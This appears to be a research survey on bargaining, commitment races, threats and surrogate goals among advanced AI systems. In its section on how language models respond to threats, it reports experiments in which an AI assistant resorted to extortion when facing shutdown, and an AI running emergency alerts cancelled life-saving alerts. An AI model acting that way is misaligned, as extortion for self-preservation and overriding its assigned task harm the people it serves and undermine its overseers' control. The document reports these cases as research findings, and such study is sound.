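The same problem arises without considerations of fairness. Suppose two parties divide a prize worth 1, and each demands either 0.6 or 0.4 without knowing what the other will demand. Each gets what it demands unless both demand 0.6, in which case both get nothing. There are two equilibria in which one party demands 0.6 and the other 0.4, and each party prefers the one in which it gets 0.6.

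In the remaining equilibrium, both sides choose at random between demanding 0.4 and 0.6. A demand of 0.4 always yields 0.4. If the other side demands 0.6 with probability p, a demand of 0.6 yields 0.6(1 − p) on average, so the two demands are equally good when p is one-third. One time in nine, both sides demand 0.6 and get nothing. Four times in nine, both demand 0.4 and leave 0.2 unclaimed. The average loss is 1/9 + (4/9 × 0.2), or a fifth of the prize. Each side gets 0.4 on average, the same as if it had always demanded 0.4.

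A more destructive clash would be rarer. If a clash gave each side a payoff of −1, each would demand 0.6 only one time in eight, so they would clash one time in 64, and each would still get 0.4 on average. But this assumes that each side judges the other correctly. In the original game, if each thinks the other will demand 0.6 only one time in five, each expects to get 0.48 by demanding 0.6, so both do and they clash every time.

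DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), doubts that even very capable AIs would judge one another well enough to avoid making incompatible demands. Rational agents can reason in different ways, and a rival's past behaviour may be a poor guide to a decision with much higher stakes. An agent may also have a reason to avoid learning what its rival will demand, because it would then have to adapt to that demand.

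### Why parties may bind themselves too soon

If one party can bind itself to demand 0.6 and show this before the other commits, the second does best to demand 0.4, so each wants to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares this commitment race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Threats are one kind of commitment that can win such a race.

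An AI can gain the advantage of going first without acting earlier in time. A rival that can predict its commitment is in much the same position as one that has seen it, and will adapt its own demand. So an AI can have reason to commit before it has worked out what its rival will do. Both sides would choose better if they learned more, but each gains by stopping early.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. When they meet years later, they go to war.

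Such fights are fairly rare among people, partly because people can't easily bind themselves. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that could edit its own code might make a resolution like that permanent. Concern for reputation also usually restrains bullies, but it may not if the outcome of a single encounter matters enough. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

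### Whether the other side gives way

Committing first helps only if the other side then concedes. One proposal is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones often enough that the other side doesn't benefit from making them. If the homesteaders think six galaxies each is fair and the utilitarians demand eight, the homesteaders can accept with a probability just under three-quarters. The utilitarians would then get slightly less than six galaxies on average, so they gain nothing by asking for eight.

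In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni objects that this deters only parties who take it into account when they choose their demands. Utilitarians who have already bound themselves without considering it will still demand eight. The talks then fail a quarter of the time, at an average loss of three galaxies. DiGiovanni expects very capable agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since fair demands are safer than greedy ones, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. These arguments depend on nearly everyone adopting the same policy, and agents with the same theory of rational choice might still apply it differently.

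### Commitments that can adjust

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes a typical clash in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add a clause that lowers its demand if the other has also demanded 60 percent. But a rival who expects such a clause can safely demand 60 percent without including one. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about waiting. If Bob looks up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, her program may be able to detect this and raise its demand.

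The parties are then back in the demand game, except that they choose between a rigid program and a flexible one. Flexibility still helps a great deal if two flexible programs split the prize evenly. A flexible program then gets 0.5 from another flexible one and 0.4 from a rigid one, while a rigid program gets 0.6 from a flexible one and nothing from another rigid one. In the mixed equilibrium, each side is rigid one time in five, so they clash one time in 25, and the average loss falls from a fifth of the prize to a twenty-fifth. The gain depends on both programs treating the same split as even, which is easy with a prize worth 1 but not with the twelve galaxies.

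Parties could also revise commitments when they think of something new. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin imagine that Alice commits never to swerve in Chicken, without having considered that her opponent might be someone who never swerves either. She loses 1 if she alone swerves and 10 if they crash. When she sees her opponent keep going, she first thinks of this possibility and asks what she should have committed to if she had thought of it at the start. She swerves if she would have given it more than a one in ten chance at that point. An AI that bound itself to Nash's rule because it had never considered the alternative could correct itself in the same way.

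Alice can adopt this policy without anyone's agreement, but it makes her exploitable. An ordinary opponent who foresees her reasoning will keep going to make her wonder whether he is the stubborn kind. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation while following the plan it now thinks would have been best from the start. They would accept some exploitation. The policy also corrects only oversights, so it doesn't help when a party understands the alternatives and still prefers not to know what its rival will demand.

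### Settling for a worse deal

Parties who disagree about fairness could each accept less than they think they deserve. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side gets less than it would have got from one you consider fair. In one example, each side gets 8 without a deal. You think 12 each is fair, and the other side thinks it should get 13 and you 11. You could settle on 10 for you and 11 for them. Neither of you gains from your own idea of fairness, but you both get more than 8. By the same principle, the homesteaders could take slightly under four galaxies and the utilitarians slightly under six, and they would waste about two.

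A commenter on DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) proposes a graduated penalty with a similar effect. Suppose two parties each demand 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with x percent, then x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so x = 47. They lose 6 percent of the prize instead of all of it. If both had demanded 60 percent, the same rule would leave them with 20 percent each.

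*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) shows how hard it is to go further than this. It originally argued that an AI could escape a rival's influence by committing before it simulated the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

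A milder clash also encourages bolder demands. In the demand game, if a clash left each side with 0.2 instead of nothing, each would demand 0.6 half the time instead of a third of the time. Their average would still be 0.4, so the cushion would save nothing. DiGiovanni raises a related problem with Yudkowsky's proposal. A party that expects its rival to back down may refuse to take part, because the rival might become bolder if it knew that both were protected from the worst outcome. (A later section covers ways to soften clashes while leaving everyone's demands unchanged.)

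### Agreeing on a referee

If the parties to the demand game can agree beforehand, they can avoid incompatible demands by tossing a coin that both can see. The winner demands 0.6 and the loser 0.4. The loser would get nothing if it also demanded 0.6, so nobody has to enforce the result. Each side gets 0.5 on average, and they waste nothing.

Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard of fairness recommends a fair coin toss when the two sides' positions are symmetrical. When they aren't, the standards can conflict. In one of their games, the players can get either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. The 4 and 1 outcome has the larger total, 2 and 2 is better for the worse-off player, and a fair coin toss between them gives the largest product of the players' average gains. The players would therefore have to agree on a standard before they could agree on whether to toss a coin.

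A trusted third party could collect both sides' commitments and reveal them at the same time, or refuse to register two that conflict. But if it resolves conflicts by keeping the earlier commitment, the parties will race to register. An arbiter who chooses the split avoids this if both sides accept the arbiter before either binds itself, but a party that expects to win the race has no reason to accept.

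Coin flips, arbiters and shared standards all need prior agreement. A party can adopt fallback offers or revisable commitments on its own, but they prevent a clash only if its rival is flexible too. AI developers could act early, for example by publishing instructions that require their systems to bargain impartially, which DiGiovanni lists as a possible early commitment. Waiting for smarter AI may not be enough, because a rival's AI will become smarter too. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* makes the related point that cooperation is a process of selecting among equilibria, and an agent trained to solve problems alone gets no practice at that.

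### Early evidence from language models

Language models already face a mild version of this trade-off. In the MIT negotiation competition, friendlier agents earned less per deal but reached more deals. However, the agents could not lock in a demand, and a failed chair sale does far less harm than a war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests of whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about those alternatives, even when given plenty of background. The center plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. In some tests, the user will ask for the rash commitment, since an obedient AI may bind its owner to a demand that no rival will accept. The center expects that clear failures may appear in only a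 small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how well the results will apply to later models.

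## Threats, and what it costs when they are carried out

When two parties clash in the demand game, both get nothing, but neither set out to hurt the other. A party that makes a threat, by contrast, commits to causing harm unless the other side gives something up. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that threats could undo the benefits of trade. They note that researchers have published little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

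### Extortion, deterrence and hard bargaining

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. This meets the conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations* because Alice does best if Bob pays, Bob would rather she had done nothing, and pressing the button would leave both of them worse off than if she had done nothing.

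Hard bargaining lacks the last of these features. If Alice owns a painting that Bob wants and won't sell it for less than $1,000, she is in effect threatening to walk away. But if she does, Bob still has his $10,000.

Deterrence is a threat to cause harm only if the other side does harm first. Suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he promises to press it if she presses hers. He is threatening her, but he only wants her to leave him alone.

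### The dispute over the baseline

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about whether a demand is extortion, because they measure the harm against different baselines. One baseline is no contact, meaning what the target would have had if the other party didn't exist. Another is the status quo, and a third is the target's fair share. The table shows whether carrying out each threat would leave the target worse off than each baseline.

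| Threat | Worse than no contact? | Worse than the status quo? | Worse than a fair share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers will strike unless their pay rises | No | Yes | Only if their present pay is fair |
| A country will stop trading with a neighbour unless it ends an invasion | No | Yes | No, if invaders have no claim to trade |
| Customers will boycott a shop unless it ends segregation | No | Yes | No, if the shop has no claim to their custom |
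| Alice will mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, pays her | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The no-contact baseline seems to sort these cases well, since it singles out Alice. But under it, a person with all the water could also demand everything from a person with all the food, because both would die without a trade. It works badly for unclaimed resources too. If the monument-builders didn't exist, each of the other three groups might have thirty-three galaxies instead of twenty-five, so even peaceful monument-builders leave them worse off than they would be with no contact.

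The status quo is easier to observe, but people often disagree about what it is. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the Americans in the Cuban missile crisis thought the normal state of affairs was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles with their allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Using the status quo as the baseline also treats some ordinary offers as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

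A fair-share baseline avoids that problem but needs an agreed standard of fairness, which rival powers may not have.

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) proposes a test that needs no moral standard. He asks whether the threatened act would have happened if threats had been impossible. If not, the threat is contrived, and courts should refuse to enforce any deal it produced. If a supplier would have broken a contract anyway because someone else offered a higher price, telling the customer is only a warning. Forbidding the warning would hurt both sides, because the supplier would break the contract without giving the customer a chance to offer better terms.

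Suppose a farmer already keeps animals in poor conditions for profit and offers to stop if Bob pays. Bob is worse off than if the farmer had never existed, but by Elhauge's test the farmer is offering a trade. Alice, whose only use for the animals is to upset Bob, is making a contrived threat.

The test also covers parties who first change their own incentives. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a group could modify itself to produce things others hate unless they hand over resources. By the time it made the demand, it would sincerely intend to carry out its threat. Schelling defined a warning by what the speaker would want to do just before speaking, so the group's demand would count as a warning. Elhauge would still call it a contrived threat, because the group wouldn't have modified itself if it couldn't have made demands.

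Applied literally, though, Elhauge's test also covers strikes and deterrence. Workers wouldn't stay at home if they had nothing to gain by it, and Bob would never press his button for its own sake. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept retaliation because the possibility of it keeps people cooperative, which benefits the average person, and condemn extortion because the possibility of it harms the average person. This explains why people accept laws that punish bystanders for failing to help in an emergency, although for a complete egoist such a law is technically extortion.

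Powers that share the galaxies might do best to pick a baseline, even an imperfect one, before anyone makes a demand. *Extortion and trade negotiations* argues that a known baseline matters more than exactly the right one, because people can adjust to one they know.

### Why anyone would carry out a threat

If Alice knows Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him, since pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she knows he will pay, she never has to press it. So it seems well-informed parties would never carry out threats. Fearon raised the same puzzle about war between states, and Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, raises it about advanced AI.

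Hidden information is one reason threats get carried out. Suppose Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Threatening him is then worthwhile if the chance that he will pay is above one-third. If the chance is one-half, she gains $250 on average, but half of such threats end with Bob losing everything. AI inspectors could reduce this risk by verifying which parties would refuse. Those parties have good reason to prove it, because Alice would then leave them alone. But she could also infer that anyone who offered no proof would probably pay. Fewer threats would be carried out, but the people she did threaten would be more certain to pay.

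Parties may also bind themselves without seeing what the other side has done. If Alice has bound an AI to press the button after any refusal, and Bob has bound his to refuse every threat, Alice's AI will press the button even though neither of them wanted that. AI makes this more likely by making binding commitments easier. Letting the two sides read each other's code doesn't settle who backs down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that Alice might give up when she sees that Bob will refuse, or Bob might give in when he sees that Alice will carry out her threat.

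Reputation can also make it worthwhile to carry out a threat. If Alice expects to make ten more demands of the same kind, pressing the button now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of payment each time by more than about three percentage points. Her victims have a similar reason to refuse, because paying invites others to threaten them. AI could weaken or strengthen these incentives. A party that can prove what its AI will do has less need to build a reputation by carrying out threats, but an AI that negotiates in thousands of places has much more reputation to protect.

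Other threats are carried out by mistake. Elhauge notes that a target who thinks a real threat is a bluff will refuse, and both sides then suffer. Each side may also think it is the one resisting extortion, as in the Cuban missile crisis. Better forecasts should make such errors rarer. But if threats are carried out automatically, no one has a chance to reconsider, so the errors that remain could do more damage.

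Finally, some people may want to cause the harm. If Alice enjoyed ruining Bob, pressing the button might leave her no worse off overall, and his $1,000 would be paying her to give up a pleasure. Obedient AI seems to make this worse. A cruel ruler today needs many people to carry out orders, and some may refuse, whereas an AI that does whatever its owner wants would not. Developers could train AI to refuse, but it would then no longer be completely obedient. AI might also develop cruel tendencies of its own. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group's experimental work now concentrates on malevolent personalities in AI models.

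### How little it takes to cancel the good

Suppose that executed threats use up a fraction f of all resources, and that each unit spent on them does r times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The good amounts to 1 − f and the harm to rf, so the net value of the future is

(1 − f) − rf = 1 − (1 + r)f.

This reaches zero when f = 1/(1 + r).

| Harm per unit, relative to good (r) | Share of resources that cancels half the value | Share that cancels all of it |
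|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 1% |

Forethought's *Better Futures* makes the same point with an example in which executed threats take up 1 percent of resources. If harm and good weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percent of its potential value. If harm weighs a hundred times as much as good, the future is worse than nothing.

In the example with the hundred galaxies, the monument-builders threatened to fill five of them with animals in pain. Carrying out that threat would cancel all the good in the other ninety-five if a galaxy of suffering were nineteen times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. The ratio r could be this high because agony outweighs an equal amount of pleasure, as many people think, or because the same matter and energy can produce more suffering than happiness.

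A small chance that many threats are carried out does as much damage on average as a certainty that a few are. If r is 99 and there is a one in ten chance that a tenth of all resources go to executed threats, the future is worth −9 if that happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of zero. The "destroyers" in the earlier model of power-holders are the extreme case, since any one of them could ruin everything.

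### Which moral views are most exposed

The calculation above assumes that value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources. On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good the future can be, so once there are enough flourishing galaxies, adding more makes little difference. How the view combines good and bad things then matters. A joint view subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to the result. A separate view limits the good and the bad separately, then subtracts.

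Suppose that one flourishing galaxy brings the future halfway to its upper limit, and that g of them bring it g/(g + 1) of the way. Bad galaxies count towards a lower limit by the same formula. If a view has no lower limit, each unit of harm subtracts as much as the upper limit is worth. The table shows the value of a future with ninety-nine flourishing galaxies and one used to carry out a threat. The figures are percentages of the upper limit, except for the unbounded view, where they are percentages of what a hundred flourishing galaxies would be worth.

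| Moral view | r = 1 | r = 9 | r = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| Bounded, good and bad added jointly | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Bounded both ways, added separately | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| Bounded above only, added separately | −1% | −801% | −9,801% |

A bounded view that adds good and bad jointly is the least affected by harm, unless harm weighs very heavily. One bad galaxy among ninety-nine good ones hardly matters, because there is far more good than the view needs. On views that add good and bad separately, the ninety-ninth good galaxy adds almost nothing, while the first bad one does great damage. Better Futures gives an extreme case, in which a good society around a single star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value. If civilisation spreads to all 10²² reachable stars and just one part in 10²² is bad, the future is no longer near-best on a separate view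 that treats good and bad symmetrically.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect trade to produce a near-best future only if the correct view is bounded, adds good and bad jointly and doesn't weigh harm heavily. If the correct view is unbounded, they think the result is uncertain even when harm weighs no more than good, because parties with linear preferences gain less from trading with one another. If nobody carried out threats, trade would fall short of a near-best future only on unbounded views.

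MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the forgiving view. On a joint view, a tiny change in the balance can turn a worthless future into an excellent one. In the last column of the table, the single bad galaxy makes the difference between a worthless future and one that is 99 percent as good as possible. Since nobody knows which view is correct, and most of these views are very sensitive to executed threats, the two conclude that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that takes considerable sacrifice.

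### When the victim pays

A threat can also do great damage even if nobody carries it out. Suppose the utilitarians think a galaxy of suffering is nine times as bad as a flourishing one is good. To them, the five galaxies that the monument-builders threaten to fill with animals in pain would be as bad as forty-five flourishing galaxies would be good. If they were sure the monument-builders would carry out the threat, the utilitarians would rather give up all twenty-five of their own galaxies. The monument-builders would be risking five galaxies to gain twenty-five, and no animal would suffer if the utilitarians gave in.

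MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so would lose resources. In the earlier auction for distant galaxies, two bodhisattvas and one equally rich rival produced a future with two-thirds of its possible value. If the rival extorted half of the bodhisattvas' galaxies, the future would have only a third of its possible value. People who care about what happens everywhere are also easier to threaten than homesteaders, who care mostly about one galaxy.

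### Refusing to pay

An obvious response is to never give in. If everyone knows that Bob always refuses, a party that only wants his money has no reason to threaten him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States' public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. Even if Bob pays slightly less than a third of the time, Alice loses money on average by threatening him.

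But the policy works only if Alice knows about it and adapts to it. If she has already bound herself to press the button, or would enjoy pressing it, Bob loses his $10,000. If she can't tell who will refuse, she has to go by how likely people in general are to refuse, so about two-thirds of possible victims would have to refuse before threats stopped being profitable. Each refuser would bear the full loss from any threat carried out against them, while everyone would benefit from the deterrence. Resistance is therefore a public good, and people have an incentive to leave it to others.

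A party that refuses to give in to threats also has to decide what counts as one. If it used the status quo as its baseline, it would treat every strike and every price rise as extortion and miss many good deals.

Counterthreats can also help. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares what a threatener can gain with what she can lose. Without Bob's button, Alice can gain $1,000 and lose $500. If Bob is certain to press his button in reply, she can lose $2,500, so a threat is worthwhile only if the chance that he will pay is above 71 percent. But if deterrence fails, Bob's reply costs the two of them another $3,000 in total. His preparations may also make others think he is planning threats of his own.

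### Whether everyone would accept a ban

A shared law could stop extortion without requiring any individual to refuse a demand. Elhauge would void deals produced by contrived threats, which would remove the reason to make such threats. Courts would have to establish what the threatener would otherwise have done, which is often hard to prove. It might be easier to prove with AI if courts could examine the plans an AI drew up before it made the demand.

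MacAskill and Moorhouse note that existing law punishes threats to commit crimes, particularly violence, but not every threat to destroy something of value. They suspect that an objective line may be very difficult to draw. A law could instead forbid the harmful acts themselves, but the parties disagree about which acts are harmful, since the conservationists think settling a galaxy ruins it and the utilitarians think leaving it empty wastes it. The parties could probably agree to ban acts that nobody wants for their own sake, such as creating animals in order to hurt them, because they would lose only the ability to make the threat.

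Whether the parties would sign a ban on threats depends on whether they expect to make threats or receive them. Suppose that in encounters like the one between Alice and Bob, half of the victims pay and the rest lose everything. The threatener then gains $250 on average, and the victim loses $5,500. A party that cared only about its own money would favour a ban unless it thought it was more than 22 times as likely to be the threatener as the victim.

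This is a good reason to agree on a ban early, while most parties are still unsure. Once the monument-builders know that they have little to fear and can extract ten galaxies from the utilitarians, they will want about ten galaxies in return for signing, which is as much as the utilitarians had hoped the ban would save them.

A ban also needs enforcement. Suppose inspectors and police would cut the share of resources going to executed threats from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. On the linear view, it is worth spending up to 0.9 × (1 + r) percent of all resources on them. That is 1.8 percent if r is 1, 9 percent if r is 9, and 90 percent if r is 99. Parties that agreed on the ban would therefore still disagree about how much to spend on enforcing it, and those most horrified by the threats would probably have to contribute most of the resources. An enforcer strong enough to stop threats across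 many galaxies could also make very effective threats of its own.

### How language models respond to threats

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents respond to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which a person or business faces a threat, and sampled each model's decision twenty times per scenario. In one, a rival threatens to spend money on hostile advertising unless the user ends a campaign. They first measured the models' default behavior so that they could test surrogate goals, which the next section explains.

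In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in too readily. Even strong models often yielded as much to pointless threats, such as a rival's threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. A delegate that did this would be easy to exploit, since anyone could demand money from it without having the means to do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models have seen very few pointless threats in their training data, and that a person who makes a strange threat there usually has some reason to think it will work. Before running the main experiment, the researchers had to instruct the models to ignore pointless threats. They trained their own versions of GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so these results may be weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

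Models have also made threats. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant that managed a company's email resorted to extortion when it faced shutdown. In another simulation, an AI in charge of emergency alerts cancelled them 65 percent of the time, although it knew they would have saved a person's life. The argument for AI bargaining assumes that models won't pursue ends their owners haven't chosen, as these models did. But the experiments suggest that current models can behave this way, and an owner who wanted such behaviour might only need to ask for it. In the BazaarBench simulations described earlier, agents cheated other traders more often when the researchers instructed them to exploit people.

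Current agents may still be poor at choosing demands. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. Those agents understood this information accurately and early, but they didn't reliably get better deals, and the better-informed side often got less in return for its concessions. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent that behaved this way would be vulnerable to anyone who opened with an extreme demand, with or without a threat.

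## Surrogate goals and safer ways to disagree

Refusing, deterring and banning threats all change who gives in. Another approach changes only what happens when nobody gives in. The best-known version is the surrogate goal, a harmless thing that an owner makes an AI care about so that threats target it instead of what really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

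Suppose the monument-builders demand four galaxies from the utilitarians and threaten to fill five of their own with animals in pain if refused. The utilitarians think this would be as bad as fifty flourishing galaxies would be good. Their AI gives in nine times out of ten. On average, they lose 3.6 galaxies in concessions and the equivalent of 5 (a tenth of fifty) when the monument-builders carry out the threat, for a total of 8.6.

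In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent who decides to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The utilitarians could likewise build an AI that reacts to five galaxies full of such spheres exactly as it reacts to five galaxies full of suffering. The monument-builders can then threaten to make spheres. They still gain 3.6 galaxies on average and sacrifice half a galaxy (a tenth of five), so they have no reason to object. But a refusal now leads only to spheres, so the utilitarians' expected loss falls from 8.6 to 3.6.

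Baumann chose the sphere because almost nobody would make one except to carry out a threat, so the new goal rarely interferes with the AI's other work. Alternatively, the AI could care about spheres only when someone makes them for that purpose. It would then need to tell threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

### Delegates who play a different game

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever strategies they would have used. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduced safe Pareto improvements with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send soldiers.

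If both countries send soldiers and demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 5. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country without soldiers risks invasion by an armed neighbour, so both delegates will certainly send soldiers, but nobody knows whether they will demand the desert.

The governments can jointly tell their delegates to leave the soldiers at home and bargain as if the payoffs were those of the armed dispute, including the loss of 5 if both insist. The delegates face the same choice as before, so each should demand the desert exactly when it would have sent soldiers to demand it. If one backs down, the countries get 2 and 0, as they would have in the armed dispute. If both insist, they reach an unarmed stalemate worth 1 to each instead of a war.

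The change is safe because neither government has to predict what the delegates will do or agree on a fair division. If each is sure that the other would have backed down, both would reject a coin toss for the desert, but both can still accept the new instructions.

The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Delegates who treated the loss of 5 as a fiction would insist more often, and the guarantee would fail. Finding such improvements is also NP-complete under some assumptions, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

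DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes another gap, which Oesterheld pointed out. The new instructions are better than telling the delegates to play the original game, but a government has other options. If Aliceland thinks that Bobbesia's delegate would back down when faced with a delegate under an unbreakable order to invade, it may prefer to give its own delegate that order.

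### Why a clash has to stay costly

It is difficult to make a delegate care about fictional payoffs and to prove that it does. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses promises about actions instead. The players first promise what they will do for every combination of words they might write down, then each writes down a word, and they reveal the words together. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises of this kind, which others can check by watching what the players do.

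In one version of Chicken, the second player has an extra option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and himself nothing. He would never choose it on his own, because swerving always gives him more. But it produces the largest total payoff, so the players can use it in their agreement. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| What the players write | Original game | New game | What they have promised to do |
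|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with a probability of 5 in 12; otherwise both swerve |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays him 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays him 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays him 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change how attractive daring is compared with swerving, so the players should dare as often as before, and neither ever does worse.

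If the players promised never to crash, they would dare more often, just as a milder clash encouraged bolder demands in the demand game. A safe improvement therefore has to improve the other outcomes in proportion.

In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash yields a total of 6, so the players have no surplus to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell a contract to an outsider. Under the contract, if both players write "dare", they choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing and pay the outsider 24. This leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. If each dares one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth two-thirds of a point to the buyer. The players share that price, which raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the maximum possible in the game.

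The buyer must be unable to influence the players, and the players must not learn the price until they have finished. Rivals who share the whole universe may struggle to find such a buyer, but two separate pairs of rivals could swap contracts with each other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe improvements in 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because players can disagree about who should pay whom, which brings back the original bargaining problem with less at stake.

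### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must choose a time for their owners to meet. The owners get payoffs of 3 and 1 if they meet at the first time, 1 and 3 at the second, and 1 each at the third. If the assistants choose different times, the owners don't meet and both get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite time because it expects the other to give in.

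A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes something better for both. Here both could propose the third time. If the proposals match, they adopt that outcome. Otherwise, each does what it would have done anyway.

The monument-builders and the utilitarians could use such programs in their dispute over ten galaxies. If talks failed, they would hold a lottery for all ten, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning a war, which is 60 percent for the monument-builders. The monument-builders would then expect six galaxies and the utilitarians four, compared with five and three from war.

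DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players whose beliefs meet certain conditions expect to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. The main condition is that each player is certain that nobody will treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. Players don't need to predict one another correctly.

The paper's main theorem puts a lower bound on each player's result. Each program announces a range of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other side's program. It adds outcomes that are better for the other side only up to the worst result that side would get from any efficient deal, so the other side gains nothing by bargaining harder to obtain them. If both programs do this, each player gets at least its own worst efficient result, which is 1 for each owner in the meeting example. The theorem also requires that the players choose their programs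 independently, can read the code exactly, and are certain that others won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing offers of their own.

The floor can be very low. A deal that gives one side all ten galaxies wastes nothing, so it counts as efficient, and each side's floor in that dispute is therefore zero. Both sides would do better than zero even in a war. The theorem is most useful where war would be worse than surrender.

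DiGiovanni has since found a flaw in the published method. Its program offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, including one that demands more because it can rely on the fallback. Offering the fallback only to programs that don't raise their demands in this way seems to fix the flaw, but he has not yet confirmed this formally.

### Whether a threatener will aim at the token

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the AI really has it. Suppose the monument-builders think there is a 10 percent chance that the utilitarians' AI doesn't care about spheres and will refuse every threat to make them. Threatening to make spheres then succeeds 81 percent of the time and brings them 2.3 galaxies on average, after subtracting what they lose by carrying out the threat when it fails. Threatening the animals still brings 3.1, so they will do that instead.

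The AI can make up for some of the monument-builders' doubt by giving in to threats against the token that would take fewer resources to carry out. In this example, it would have to react to a threat of three-quarters of a galaxy of spheres roughly as it reacts to a threat of five galaxies of suffering. If their doubt were above about 14 percent, even a threat against the token that took no resources to carry out would gain them less than a threat against the animals.

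Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. He therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI from the start. If nobody believes the announcement, threats target the original goal as before, so the attempt does no harm.

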